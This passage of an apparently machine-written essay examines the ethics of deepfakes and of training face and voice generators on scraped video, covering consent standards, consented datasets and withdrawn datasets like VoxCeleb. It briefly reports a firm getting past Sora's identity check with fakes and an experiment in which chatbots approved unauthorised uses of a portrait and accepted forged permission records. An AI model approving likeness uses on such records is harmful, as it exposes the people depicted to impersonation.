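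This makes the wrong depend heavily on the tool. A patient animator could build the same video by hand, and it would be odd if the target could complain only about the version made with a neural network. Lookalikes raise a similar problem. Miles Fisher, who strongly resembles Tom Cruise, became popular on TikTok with deepfakes of him. If Fisher did the impression without software, he would be using his own face and skill, and Cruise would have little to complain about. With the software he also uses Cruise's face, though some viewers might barely see the difference. Kirkpatrick also admits that he cannot persuade someone who sees nothing wrong in a private deepfake, and calls this a stalemate.

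Benn (2025) makes a narrower argument in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*. People who agree to have sex have not agreed to be filmed, so someone who secretly films a couple in a holiday flat wrongs them even if the sex was consensual. A sexual image therefore needs its own consent. Benn argues that this is partly because the people in it are recognisable, as the person in a deepfake usually is. The argument covers only pornography, so it does not imply that cartoonists or hairdressers do anything wrong. It would give the nurse grounds to object to an intimate deepfake, but not to a labelled joke about the hospital canteen.

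In practice, Öhman's conditions hardly ever hold. Unlike a fantasy, a file can be copied, stolen or found on an old laptop. A person who makes a sexual deepfake exposes the target to that risk without asking. That is enough to make real private deepfakes wrong, even if an action is wrong only when it harms someone or might do so.

### Having to answer for a fake

A fake that nobody believes can still pressure its target to respond. Rini and Cohen illustrate this with a legend, almost certainly untrue, that the American politician Lyndon Johnson wanted an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. The aide protested that no one would believe it. Johnson knew that, but wanted to make his opponent deny it. Rini and Cohen then imagine the same rumour as a deepfake. Comedians joke about it, opponents come to rallies in pig costumes, and the targeted politician eventually has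 to call a press conference.

Rini and Cohen use the term *illocutionary harm* for illegitimately forcing someone to make a statement, such as a denial, that they would rather not make. They consider it a separate harm from distress or a damaged reputation, and compare it to regimes forcing citizens to write confessions. It can happen even when the fake is accurate. In 2001 a tabloid published real photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, and for several years she avoided discussing the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake of her announcing that she was a lesbian would have forced her to confirm or deny it.

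Satire and honest reporting also force public figures to answer questions they would rather avoid, so the argument depends on the word "illegitimately". Rini and Cohen explain the word mostly through examples of coercion and fabrication. This leaves the status of realistic satire unclear, because it is fabricated but many people consider it fair. Labeling a video as fake removes much of the pressure on the target to deny it, though perhaps not all if people keep laughing. A fake that nobody sees cannot cause this harm.

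Rini and Cohen's most speculative worry is that deepfakes could make people doubt their own memories. They cite experiments in which people saw doctored photographs of themselves with products they had not chosen, and many then said these were their favourites. In another experiment, people who saw a fake video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many made up reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen imagine a tormentor who posts a stream of slightly altered videos until the victim no longer trusts any memory. They call this *panoptic gaslighting* and think it could break a person's sense of being the same person over time. The experiments tested single events, so they do not show that such a campaign would work. Clearly labelling the videos as fake would defeat it, because the victim has to at least half believe them.

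Rini and Cohen's third harm, *virtual domination*, does not depend on deception. Users of the early Reddit forum for deepfakes requested particular actresses in particular sexual acts, which Rini and Cohen compare to ordering toppings on a pizza. The users knew that the videos were fake. On this view, they partly enjoyed the power to make a specific woman do as they liked. Labelling the video as fake or keeping it private does not change that.

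Rini and Cohen concede that forged letters and messages from a stolen phone could cause many of these harms. In their view, the practical difference is that deepfakes make such harms easy enough for jealous colleagues and bored teenagers to inflict.

### Likeness as property

If people own their likeness, the wrong is much simpler to explain, because whoever uses it without permission takes something that belongs to someone else. Sturino (2023) defends this view in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* after rejecting two others.

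Sturino objects to treating the wrong as a breach of privacy, because a faker who works from published pictures does not pry into anyone's life. The target may feel invaded, but an unflattering film biography can feel just as invasive, and a rule based on such feelings would also threaten journalists, comedians and satirists.

Defamation covers malicious fakes presented as real, but it fits labelled ones badly. People also disagree about what damages a reputation. A fake video of someone eating beef would be harmless in most places but a scandal in some religious communities. A property right avoids these disputes because the only question is whether the person gave permission. It also covers the dead more easily than de Ruiter's account, since owners can leave their property to heirs.

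This simplicity causes problems. An owner can refuse for any reason or none, so a politician could forbid every realistic satire, which is hard to reconcile with Sturino's concern for free expression. Lookalikes are also a difficulty, because Fisher owns his face just as Cruise owns his.

If a likeness is property, its owner can also sell it. *Navigating Actors' Publicity Rights in the Age of Deepfakes and A.I* (2023) notes that a controversy over the actor Bruce Willis led some people to ask why the law lets anyone transfer the rights to their likeness. Suppose the nurse signed such rights away to the health channel for a small fee, and the channel then made the nurse endorse a supplement the nurse thinks dangerous. On a simple property view, the channel has done nothing wrong. Most people would disagree, which suggests that the complaint is more about the nurse as a person than about an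 asset. A defender of the property view could reply that some property should be impossible to sell, but that moves the view close to Kirkpatrick's. He regards the two as compatible because he thinks the value of owning things rests partly on authority over them. Goodyear (2026), in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, similarly proposes protecting dignity with a right best known for protecting celebrities' earnings.

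### A cryptographer in a voice-and-face study

In every case so far, somebody has made a fake. New America's *Should Researchers Be Allowed to Use YouTube Videos and Tweets?* (2019) describes how Nick Sullivan, the head of cryptography at the internet company Cloudflare, found himself in a study in 2019 without anyone trying to fake him. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to know what a computer can guess about someone's looks from their voice. They trained a model, Speech2Face, on hundreds of thousands of YouTube examples from the AVSpeech dataset, then gave it voices and had it generate matching faces.

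A friend sent Sullivan the paper. He found a photograph of himself and a face generated by the model among its examples of success. He thought the generated face looked unlike him, apart from a similar nose and jaw. He had signed waivers for some YouTube appearances, but when he tracked down the video in the dataset, he could not remember signing one for it.

Sullivan complained mildly that, because the paper had singled him out, it would have been polite to tell or ask him. He accepted that notifying everyone in so large a collection would have been difficult. Google researchers had built AVSpeech for a different project, so anyone they notified might still not have known about Speech2Face.

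### The case for using public video

American research rules generally require scientists to get informed consent from the people they study. But the rules treat YouTube videos as publicly available information, so using them does not count as research on human subjects, even if the researchers measure the faces in detail. The idea behind this is sensible, because the researchers do not approach the people shown or ask them to do anything, and those people have already appeared where strangers can watch them.

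The strongest argument for the rule is freedom of inquiry and expression. If studying public statements required the speaker's consent, politicians, companies and extremist preachers could all refuse, and historians, journalists and critics would lose much of their material. Sturino's warning about film biographies also applies here, because some of the most valuable work reveals what its subjects would rather hide.

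The footage can also have good uses. Systems trained on faces and voices can give speech back to patients, and data from a wider range of people make these systems work better for groups that older collections neglected, as TalkVid's results for African speakers suggested. Asking everyone shown for consent would raise the cost of collecting the data and might leave out those same groups.

These arguments do not all support the same practices. Freedom of inquiry protects people who want to learn about what a speaker said or did. SpeakerVid-5M includes the nurse's interview to train models that generate faces and voices, not to learn anything about the nurse. That use therefore has to be justified by what the models are good for.

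People may also accept less than it seems when they post publicly. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told New America that people know in principle that anyone can read a tweet but picture an audience of their 200 followers. Most of the people she polled had no idea that researchers study tweets. When her team asked how they would feel about it, most were surprised, though not all were upset, and 85 percent said they would want to read the resulting paper.

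### The setting in which someone shared a video

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, makes sense of this surprise. In her view, each setting in which information moves, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, has its own norms. A doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can break the setting's norms, even if the information was never secret.

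In the nurse's case, the channel sends an interview about health to viewers, who may watch, share and argue about it. When a dataset maker takes the interview, the recipients become engineers. The information changes from what the nurse said to the positions of the nurse's joints, a score for the lips and a description of the expression. The terms change too, since engineers can copy, crop, label and pass on the clips. Speech2Face changed the flow again by using voices to guess what faces look like.

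For Nissenbaum, breaking a norm raises a presumption against the new practice, which its defenders can overcome by showing that it serves important values, or the purposes of the setting, better than the old one. Automatic subtitles also turn a speaker's voice into data, but few speakers would mind, because subtitles help people follow the interview. A system that can make anyone appear to say anything is much harder to defend as a service to people who watch health videos.

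The weak point in Nissenbaum's theory is deciding what YouTube's norms are. The site hosts children's parties, lectures and political speeches, and by 2026 many uploaders know that companies train AI on web video. Even if everyone came to expect this, it would not necessarily be a norm, because people can expect something without accepting it, just as passengers who expect pickpockets have not agreed to lose their wallets. Applying the theory therefore requires judgements about what each setting is for, and people with different interests will judge differently.

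Respecting the setting does not always mean asking permission. Ashley Patterson, a researcher at Penn State University, used YouTube videos in her dissertation on the educational experiences of biracial people. She considered telling the speakers, but some were under 18, so she would have had to contact their parents first, and the videos were candid about family and school in a way clearly not meant for parents. She decided that notifying the speakers would violate the way they had imagined the platform, but admitted that a researcher watching the videos might do so too.

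### Helping to build a tool that harms others

Researchers used YouTube videos in which people documented their hormone therapy to train a program to identify transgender people. Fiesler and other critics warned that this could endanger the people in the videos. They had described their treatment so that others could learn from it, and the researchers used those videos to build a tool that a hostile government or employer might use against them.

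The nurse's case is less clear. Suppose a general system trained partly on the interview later makes an intimate deepfake of a stranger. The nurse is not to blame, because they neither chose to contribute nor knew they had. If the VoiceBox experiment is a guide, the interview also made little difference to the result. But using someone can wrong them even if the use achieves nothing, so the small size of the contribution doesn't show that the nurse wasn't wronged.

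Benn concludes that using someone's photograph to create pornography wrongs them, even if nobody could recognise them in the result. If this also applied to training footage, every sexual deepfake from a system trained on SpeakerVid-5M would wrong everyone in the dataset, which seems far too broad. Her argument is about making an image from a particular photograph, whereas a training clip slightly changes model parameters that millions of other clips also change.

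Kirkpatrick describes a right to decide whether one's face and voice are used as raw material for synthetic performances. As worded, that right would cover training, but his reason for it does not. He wants to protect people from seeming to do things they never willed, and the nurse does not seem to do anything in a video of a stranger.

Unwilling contribution to a harmful tool seems to make an existing wrong worse rather than being a separate wrong. Suppose a neighbour takes someone's ladder without asking and uses it in a burglary. The owner can complain about the taking, and the burglary makes that complaint more serious. If the burglar had learned to climb from a book the owner wrote and sold, the owner may be horrified but has no comparable claim. Whether the nurse was wronged in the first place depends on whether using the interview broke the terms on which the nurse gave it.

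By that test, the people in the hormone-therapy videos have a strong complaint, since the tool turned what they had shared against people like them. The nurse's complaint is weaker, though it is stronger against the makers of a 2025 dataset for virtual humans, who could foresee deepfakes, than against the Oxford group, which was collecting voices for speaker identification in 2017. Everyone else in the collection shares the nurse's complaint. No single clip matters much to the finished system, but the system would not exist without the clips as a whole, so the people shown have a better claim to a joint say in its uses than any of them has to an individual say.

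## What would real consent require, and what would it leave uncovered?

If the nurse's complaint is that engineers used the interview on terms the nurse never agreed to, the obvious remedy is to ask. But not every yes counts as consent. Research ethics and data-protection law share roughly four tests:

- Consent is *informed* if the person knows what will happen to the footage and what could go wrong.
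- It is *specific* if the person agrees to a particular use, so that a yes to one use is not a yes to others.
- It is *free* if the person can refuse without paying a price for it.
- It is *revocable* if the person can change their mind later and doing so has an effect.

The nurse's agreement with the health channel was reasonably good consent to an interview on YouTube. The nurse knew the topic and where the video would appear, and could have declined, though that freedom would be less certain if the hospital's press office had arranged the interview. The agreement was not consent to training a system that generates faces and voices, because nobody mentioned that use.

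### Public videos, open licences and the uploader's word

The weakest practice is to treat a video as available because anyone can watch it. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, call this "scrape and distribute, ask questions later". They compared their own collection of real and fake videos with fourteen others made for research on detecting deepfakes. Ten had no consent from the people shown, three had it, and one had it in part. Anyone in these collections may have been faked as well as filmed, so one would expect their makers to have asked for consent more often than most dataset makers do.

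Public availability shows at most that the uploader wanted viewers. The health channel chose the "public" setting, which the nurse had no access to.

Some developers also require an open licence. *AsymTalker* uses self-collected web videos only if the platform's terms or the creator's licence allowed non-commercial research. This respects copyright, which usually belongs to whoever made the recording. If the health channel had released the interview under a Creative Commons licence so that patient groups could repost it, the interview would have passed this filter. The nurse owned no copyright in the recording and so had nothing to license. The developers' planned takedown procedure is also for "content owners", which here means the channel.

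An open licence is better evidence of consent when the uploader and the person shown are the same. A vlogger who picks an open licence has freely agreed to let strangers copy and adapt the video. But the vlogger may have picked it in 2014, thinking of remixes and subtitles. That consent was clearly free, but it may not have been informed or specific, and it cannot be withdrawn if the licence is a Creative Commons one, because those are irrevocable.

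In *Prism*, Tu, Tian and colleagues (2026) did contact the original uploaders of their videos. The team, mainly from Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent, used 100,000 clips from an earlier dataset, YouTube and its Chinese counterpart Bilibili to train a system that generates high-resolution video with sound. They messaged each uploader to ask for explicit consent to non-commercial academic use. If a video showed anyone else, the uploader also had to verify that they had legitimate authorisation over that person's likeness. The team removed every video without this verification.

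This is an improvement, and it shows that contacting uploaders is possible for a collection of this size. It would have given the nurse some protection, because an honest uploader would have contacted the nurse or refused. But the nurse would still depend on what the uploader chose to pass on, and a careless one could agree without asking. Tu and colleagues do not explain what they accepted as verification.

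Some of their footage also makes the promise hard to believe. About 7 percent of the clips show street and city scenes, including crowds of pedestrians, and another 15 percent show music, including concerts. An uploader who filmed a busy crossing cannot have authorisation from everyone on it. The team either removed such clips whenever a face was recognisable or accepted assurances that uploaders could not truthfully give.

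### Asking the people themselves

The strongest practice is to recruit people for the purpose. For DeepSpeak, Barrington and colleagues found 500 people through Prolific, the website for study participants, and paid them $7 each. The participants agreed to have their recordings, with no other identifying information, included in a public dataset. They then filmed themselves on their own equipment, answering 32 to 35 prompts:

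- two passages to read aloud, averaging 30 seconds, from which the researchers cloned their voices
- twenty more scripted passages, half of them the same for everyone
- ten questions to answer in their own words
- five to eight simple actions.

The researchers used this material to make 14,005 deepfakes with 14 video methods and three commercial voice-cloning services. For the face swaps, they paired participants who looked alike. The result is similar to what other teams made from celebrity interviews, except that the people shown had agreed to it.

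*PicturePerfect* (2026), which presents a system that replaces a face in a video with another version of the same person's face, took a similar route. Its crowd workers signed forms that explicitly allowed research and commercial use, including training AI models, and they can email at any time to ask for removal. This consent is much more specific than an open licence, although "training AI models" still covers everything from blink detection to full deepfakes.

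*Large-Scale High-Quality 3D Gaussian Head Reconstruction from Multi-View Captures* (Ntavelis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes HeadsUp, a system that turns photographs from several angles into a three-dimensional model of a head. Apple's researchers trained it on 10,000 people, each filmed in a studio by 16 cameras. All participants gave written informed consent to the use of their data, and those pictured in the paper gave separate written consent for that. The second consent is a good example of specificity, because someone may be willing to help train a system without wanting their face in a publication. Apple does not plan to release the dataset, which makes consent easier to revoke because one company holds the footage.

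Sony AI's FHIBE, published in 2025, applies the tests for consent to still images. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who were paid and can withdraw. It was built to check whether computer-vision systems work equally well for different groups. A project like this has to pay for recruitment, consent forms, checks on the pictures and handling withdrawals, and those costs continue after the dataset is released.

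Payment can conflict with the requirement that consent be freely given, since a person who badly needs money may accept terms they dislike. This is a small concern at $7 for a set of short recordings, but a larger one when companies recruit in poorer countries and ask for permanent rights. Fair payment and a real chance to withdraw reduce the problem. Refusing to pay would not solve it, because then only the company would profit from the footage.

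### Do consented datasets match scraped ones?

Consented datasets can now match some of the scraped ones in size, but not the largest.

| Collection | How people came to be in it | People | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeak | paid volunteers filmed themselves | 500 | over 50 hours |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | paid actors | 3,426 | 23,654 clips |
| Apple's head recordings | signed consent, studio | over 10,000 | images from 16 cameras |
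| DH-FaceVid-1K | mostly crowdsourcing platforms, with permission | over 20,000 | 1,200 hours |
| TalkVid | web video | 7,729 | 1,244 hours |
| SpeakerVid-5M | web video | 83,000 speaker IDs | 8,743 hours |
| AVSpeech | web video | about 150,000 | 4,700 hours |

DH-FaceVid-1K is about as large as TalkVid and shows more people, although a quarter of its clips come from older public datasets. SpeakerVid-5M has roughly 170 times as much footage as DeepSpeak.

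Participants' fees do not explain the gap. DeepSpeak has a little over six minutes of real footage per person, almost the same as the average speaker ID in SpeakerVid-5M. Paying 83,000 people $7 each would cost $581,000, not counting the recruiting platform's charges, staff, and checks on millions of clips. A team might also struggle to find so many willing people. The expense would be large for a university group but affordable for a company such as HeyGen, whose computing platform manages more than 5,000 graphics processors, according to *HeyGen Voice*. Web video is still cheaper and faster, which may be reason enough for a company to use it when nothing forces the company to ask for consent.

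Variety is harder to achieve than size. All of DeepSpeak's participants live in the United States and speak English as their first language, and 362 of the 500 described themselves as White. Their ages range from 18 to 75. The team plans to add other languages when good tools for faking them exist. Recruited people also behave differently from people in public videos. *PicturePerfect* asked its workers to perform tasks such as pretending to be shocked while looking at a screen, and acted shock differs somewhat from real shock. Apple's participants sat in the same rig under the same lights, whereas a collection of YouTube interviews shows people interrupting each other, losing their train of thought and laughing at jokes in thousands of different rooms.

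Recruiters can build some diversity into a dataset by setting quotas for age, language and ethnicity, which isn't possible with a YouTube search. FHIBE is small but covers far more countries than DeepSpeak. Natural behaviour is harder to get by recruiting people, though two volunteers on an ordinary video call would behave almost naturally.

A few thousand willing people could supply most of what a developer needs to learn about faces, if other systems behave like HeadsUp. Ntavelis and colleagues trained versions of HeadsUp on different numbers of people and used identity embeddings to measure how closely the reconstructed faces matched people the system had not seen. The similarity was 0.441 with 250 people in training and 0.888 with 8,000. Versions trained on fewer than 1,000 people failed badly on unusual faces, but most of the improvement came early, and picture quality rose only slightly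 between 4,000 people and 10,000. HeadsUp works from studio images, though, and a system that must handle bad lighting, moving cameras and dozens of languages probably needs many more people.

### Asking when somebody makes the copy

Consent to training does not settle who may copy a person's likeness with the finished system. That requires separate consent from the person being copied, whether or not they appear in the training footage.

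Research teams usually leave it to users to obtain consent. *One Shot, Any View* (2026) presents a system that regenerates a filmed scene from a new camera angle, which can show an expression the original camera never caught. The paper requires users to get authorisation from the people depicted, for both the reshoot and its intended use, and permission to use the footage. This separates consent from copyright, which a licence filter does not do. *AsymTalker* likewise tells users to get consent from the people they animate. Both rules depend entirely on the user's honesty, and people who intend to harm someone are unlikely to follow them.

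Companies that run a system on their own servers can do more, because every request passes through them, but many still do little. When the American organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning services in 2025, four required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to the voice. A stronger service has the person read a given sentence aloud and compares the recording with the sample. ByteDance's live recording requirement, introduced after the MediaStorm demonstration, works this way.

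These checks compare voices with the same sort of speaker-verification network that Mikheev and colleagues used to score their clones, and the best clones scored very close to the real speaker. A clone made with a service that has no checks may therefore pass as the real person at a service that has them. A company has to test whether the speaker is live as well as whether the voice matches, and it has to keep improving that test as fakes get better.

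The most ambitious design so far was OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025 with a feature called *cameo*. People recorded a short video of themselves, which the app used both to check their identity and to capture their likeness. They chose whether only they, people they approved, their mutual followers or everyone could put them in videos. They could later withdraw that permission and delete videos they appeared in, including other users' drafts. The feature met the four tests far better than anything dataset makers offered. Its main flaw was a lack of specificity, since people could at first control who used their likeness but not what for. OpenAI added limits on content within days.

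Sora's consent controls sometimes failed. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported getting past the identity check within a day of the launch by using fakes of well-known people. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but the method is what one would expect. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness also appeared in Sora videos although he had not opted in, and OpenAI expressed regret and tightened its safeguards. Sora's consent settings were good, but they applied only to videos made with Sora, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

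In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested whether AI systems could themselves check that a person has agreed to the use of their image. Ren gave five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi) Ren's own portrait and a request from a fictional marketing team to use it in either a conference programme or a paid skincare advertisement. In some versions, a record stated that the person shown had agreed, refused, agreed only to the other use, or agreed and then withdrawn consent. In others, there was no record, or the team merely claimed to have spoken permission.

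In the main test, the chatbots' instructions required the person's valid authorisation for any use. The chatbots allowed all 60 authorised requests and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. They respected withdrawals and did not treat permission for one purpose as permission for the other. When the instructions left out this rule and Ren asked for a brief and caption for the picture, the chatbots complied in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases.

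A second experiment added a record of where the picture came from. The pictures were either photographs or AI-generated portraits in which Ren was still recognisable. When no permission existed, the chatbots wrongly approved 5 of 15 requests to use the AI-generated portrait if it was recorded as AI-made, and 8 of 15 if the marketing team was also recorded as the file's copyright holder. They never made this mistake with the photograph, or when the person's refusal was on record. The difference between 5 and 8 could be chance. Licence filters make the same mistake, although owning a file gives no authority over the face in it.

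Ren tested one person's likeness and repeated each case three times, so the experiment shows that the mistake happens but not how often. The chatbots also accepted every record as true, so such a check would help an honest marketing department but would not stop a fraudster who writes "permission granted" in the record. A reliable version would need a register that the requester cannot edit. Ren proposes that permission should stay attached to a likeness and be checked at each use. Withdrawal could then take effect at once, because the next request would fail, but it could not undo the videos that people have already made.

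### People whom nobody can properly ask

Even careful projects film people who did not sign up. *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) describes 1,462 recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by people cooking, washing dishes and doing laundry. The wearers consented, and whoever owned the space gave permission, but family members and visitors still walked into view. The team uses software to blur faces and screens in the footage before release. Blurring suits a dataset about how people use their hands but would ruin one for generating faces, so the *PicturePerfect* team instead reviewed every video manually and excluded those with people in the background.

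*A Camera-Native Stereo VR180 Dataset* (2026) describes virtual reality footage filmed mostly in publicly accessible places. The researchers did not obtain consent from the bystanders they filmed, and they left faces unblurred because the dataset is meant to provide unaltered camera images. They restrict access and let anyone who appears ask to be removed from later versions, but a passer-by would first have to learn that the dataset exists. The risk to passers-by is probably small, since a distant face in a crowd makes poor reference footage for a deepfake, but the arrangement fails all four tests.

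Children cannot give informed consent to something that adults struggle to understand, so parents decide for them. That works tolerably when an outside researcher asks a parent with no stake in the answer, but badly on a family video channel, where the parent uploads the videos and earns money from them. The procedure that Tu and colleagues used would obtain consent from that parent that looks entirely proper. The child might object at eighteen, long after the footage had passed through several collections. Excluding children, as DeepSpeak did, avoids the problem if the age check works, but the DH-FaceVid-1K case suggests that automatic checks may not.

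The dead cannot consent either. For Sora, OpenAI required living people to opt in but allowed videos of historical figures. Users promptly made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in October 2025 the company paused videos of him at his estate's request. Shi and DiFranzo, whose work on "AI resurrection" Ren discusses, criticise systems that settle consent once, when somebody uploads the dead person's recordings. Whoever has the recordings then has permanent authority over their use, even if the rest of the family objects or the purpose changes from private mourning to advertising.

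Pistilli and Trevelin, whom Ren also cites, argue that consent given at one moment cannot cover an open-ended range of future outputs. Had the Oxford group asked every celebrity in VoxCeleb for permission in 2017, an honest form would have described speaker identification, but it could hardly have described a system that turns one photo into a talking video. A narrow form would make that later use a breach, while a broad one would have people agree to uses they could not know about.

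The usual proposal is to ask people for consent again when the use changes. This requires the dataset maker to keep everyone's contact details, which fits poorly with good privacy practice. DeepSpeak and the PicturePerfect dataset publish recordings without names or other identifying information. A maker can keep a separate, locked list of addresses, but people move, projects lose their funding, and someone who doesn't reply because their email address has changed has not consented.

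### Willing people in the data, unwilling people in the fakes

Even if all these problems were solved and every system learned only from adults who understood the terms and agreed, someone could still use the nurse's interview to copy the nurse. The interview would be in no dataset, but zero-shot cloning works on people who were not in the training footage.

HeadsUp was trained on a fully consented dataset, but it can also copy people outside that dataset. Ntavelis and colleagues tested it on 50 such people, and from ten pictures of each it built heads whose similarity to the real faces averaged 0.922. Those 50 had agreed to take part, but the program would work the same way on people who had not. HeadsUp is not practical for faking the nurse, since it normally needs pictures from carefully positioned cameras, and a single picture gives a blurred result that does not closely match the person's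 face. The systems that can animate one ordinary portrait or clone a voice from four seconds of speech don't have this limitation, and training them on consented footage would not change that. A larger and more varied group of volunteers would, if anything, improve the copies of everyone else.

Consent therefore addresses the complaint that someone took the nurse's footage, but it does little to address the fear that someone will fake the nurse. Volunteers can accept risks for themselves, but not for the strangers whom a system will copy. Barrington and colleagues seem to recognize this. All 500 people in their dataset, DeepSpeak, consented, but the researchers will not knowingly license it for developing deepfake generators, which protects people who were never asked. They do not object to others developing generators, but they do not want to add to the harm that deepfakes cause.

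## Can people be removed from a dataset, or make their footage unusable?

Consent has to come before publication, but nobody asked the celebrities in VoxCeleb or the nurse. They can only try to have their footage removed afterwards or make it useless to whoever has it. Removal can extend to a whole collection, as it did when VoxCeleb's makers withdrew theirs.

### VoxCeleb after its withdrawal

The Oxford group at first justified using the interviews by pointing out that they were on the public internet. In 2023 Rusti and colleagues reported that the group had recently removed the public download link and posted a privacy notice, in which the university claims a research exemption under Article 14(5)(b) of the UK GDPR, Britain's data protection law. Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research*, question whether the exemption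 should apply, because speaker recognition has military roots and the surveillance industry uses it widely.

By then researchers had been downloading the files for years, and other institutions kept distributing them. In August 2026 KAIST, a university in South Korea, still offered the YouTube addresses and timestamps for both of Nagrani and colleagues' collections, along with a form for requesting the sound and video files. In late 2024 Compute Canada, a research computing service, had a copy of Nagrani and colleagues' data on one of its clusters, and users got access by declaring that they had registered with Oxford. In 2024 OpenSLR's *VoxCeleb Data*, a page on a site that hosts speech resources, listed files of the speakers' identities, genders and nationalities, with copies on servers in the United States, Europe and China.

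Someone has also shared the audio as a torrent, which lets people who download the files pass them on to others, so no single host can delete them. The torrent holds about 272 gigabytes of speech from Nagrani and colleagues' two collections, but no video. The person who shared it said that the makers no longer give access and that other researchers should be able to reproduce the many papers based on the data.

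That is a serious reason. In 2020, 22 of the 103 speaker-recognition papers that Rusti and colleagues counted tested their systems only on a single VoxCeleb dataset, so nobody can check those results without the data. Some defences against voice cloning also depend on it. Leschanowsky and colleagues point out that recent rounds of ASVspoof, a competition to detect fake voices, used speaker-verification systems trained on both VoxCeleb datasets.

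Developers of talking avatars also kept using the data. *LLIA* (2025) describes an avatar from the Chinese company Meituan that holds a conversation in real time. The team collected more than 10,000 hours of video from VoxCeleb2, two other public datasets and the web, then filtered it to 171 hours for the first stage of training and 158 for the second. Footage of people listening or sitting idle was scarce, so the team animated pictures of more than a thousand people from the collected videos to produce over four hours of it. Those people may include celebrities from VoxCeleb2, whose interviews Oxford collected for voice recognition.

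Meituan's team may have obtained VoxCeleb2 before Oxford withdrew it, or from a later copy. Either way, the withdrawal did not keep the dataset out of a 2025 system or out of VidDub in 2026. The withdrawal notice probably discouraged some newcomers, and the torrent is no use to anyone who wants faces. But the KAIST lists are enough to find the interviews again on YouTube.

### Other withdrawn datasets

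Older collections of people's pictures also kept circulating after they were withdrawn. In 2021 Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined three such datasets: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photos from the web; DukeMTMC, surveillance video filmed at Duke University; and Tiny Images, a general picture collection whose makers withdrew it after an audit found offensive labels. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), they found that MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were still widely available on file-sharing sites and as *derivatives*, new datasets that others had made from the old ones. Researchers went on to use the withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in published papers. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) traced a copy of MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents, which now also lists VoxCeleb.

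Use of a withdrawn dataset may fade with time. An earlier study found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) counted four in December 2022. The drop is weak evidence that people stopped using the data, because the two teams may have searched differently and neither search would find companies that keep their code private.

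Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to hold its makers to account. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M, a vast collection of captioned web images, argues that closing a dataset after criticism is often a step backwards, because outside researchers can no longer examine it while companies keep larger collections that no outsider has ever seen. The nurse, too, can look for the interview in a public list of links but not in a withdrawn one. These are good reasons to give auditors access and to let people check whether they are included, but much weaker reasons to let anyone download the faces and voices.

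### Documentation, gates and licences

The mildest alternative to withdrawing a dataset is for its makers to document where the footage came from, whom it shows and what uses they intended. This helps developers who would avoid a dataset if they knew about its problems. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises developers to check a dataset's licence and look up how others have used it before they start, partly because just downloading some datasets can create legal liability.

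The weakness of documentation is that nobody has to write it, read it or pass it on. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, users ignore the warnings that some datasets carry, and the makers of derivatives often leave them out. VoxCeleb's entry on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, was incomplete in mid-2024. The entry, *vox celeb*, noted that the first collection included the speakers' names, but it had only the placeholder "More Information Needed" under "Social Impact of Dataset" and "Discussion of Biases".

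A *gate* requires users to apply for the data and say who they are and what they want it for. This would stop a scammer who wants to browse a collection for a trustworthy face. It also gives the dataset's makers a list of everyone who holds a copy, so they can contact those users if a person later asks to be removed. With a free download, the makers usually don't know who has the files.

Access controls fail in two ways. Researchers may switch to data that is easier to get, as they did when they left the subscription-only telephone collections for the first VoxCeleb. Companies had to pay $27,500 for access to those collections, more than seven times the university price, according to Leschanowsky and colleagues. Controls also fail when someone with a copy shares it under looser rules. Oxford's registration requirement did little to restrict access on the Canadian cluster if users there could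 get the data by ticking a box. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* makes the same point about datasets offered only for non-commercial research, whose makers cannot enforce that condition once other people have the data.

A *licence* sets conditions on people who already have the files, but VoxCeleb's sets almost none that protect the speakers. The licence text, *VoxCeleb Dataset* from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, combines a Creative Commons Attribution licence with a disclaimer of liability and does not mention consent, impersonation or removal. KAIST offers the data "for research purposes" under the same licence, but the standard terms also allow commercial use, so Meituan could reasonably have thought its avatar was permitted. The licence does not cover the speakers' privacy or publicity rights.

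A better licence could forbid generating a recognisable person without their consent, and require users to delete a clip when its subject withdraws. The withdrawn datasets in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* had no relevant terms in their licences, which probably left people with copies under no clear duty to delete them. Strict terms would influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to lose, but would have no effect on a former partner or a fraudster. Even against companies, the terms would be hard to enforce, because a dataset maker would struggle to show from a finished model which clips it was trained on, especially when developers describe their sources as vaguely as "online platforms".

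Somebody also has to enforce these measures for decades, and a university group whose students graduate every few years is badly placed to do it. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* discusses giving the job to an independent steward, an organisation that would look after a dataset from release to retirement. It could control access, keep the documentation with the data and pass on withdrawals. However, the report also gives convincing reasons for doubt, since money for maintenance is hard to find and academic careers depend on new results.

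### Publishing links instead of video

If a dataset is only a list of links, an uploader can make a video unavailable to every new user at once by deleting it or making it private. Unlike the other tools, this doesn't need the dataset maker's cooperation.

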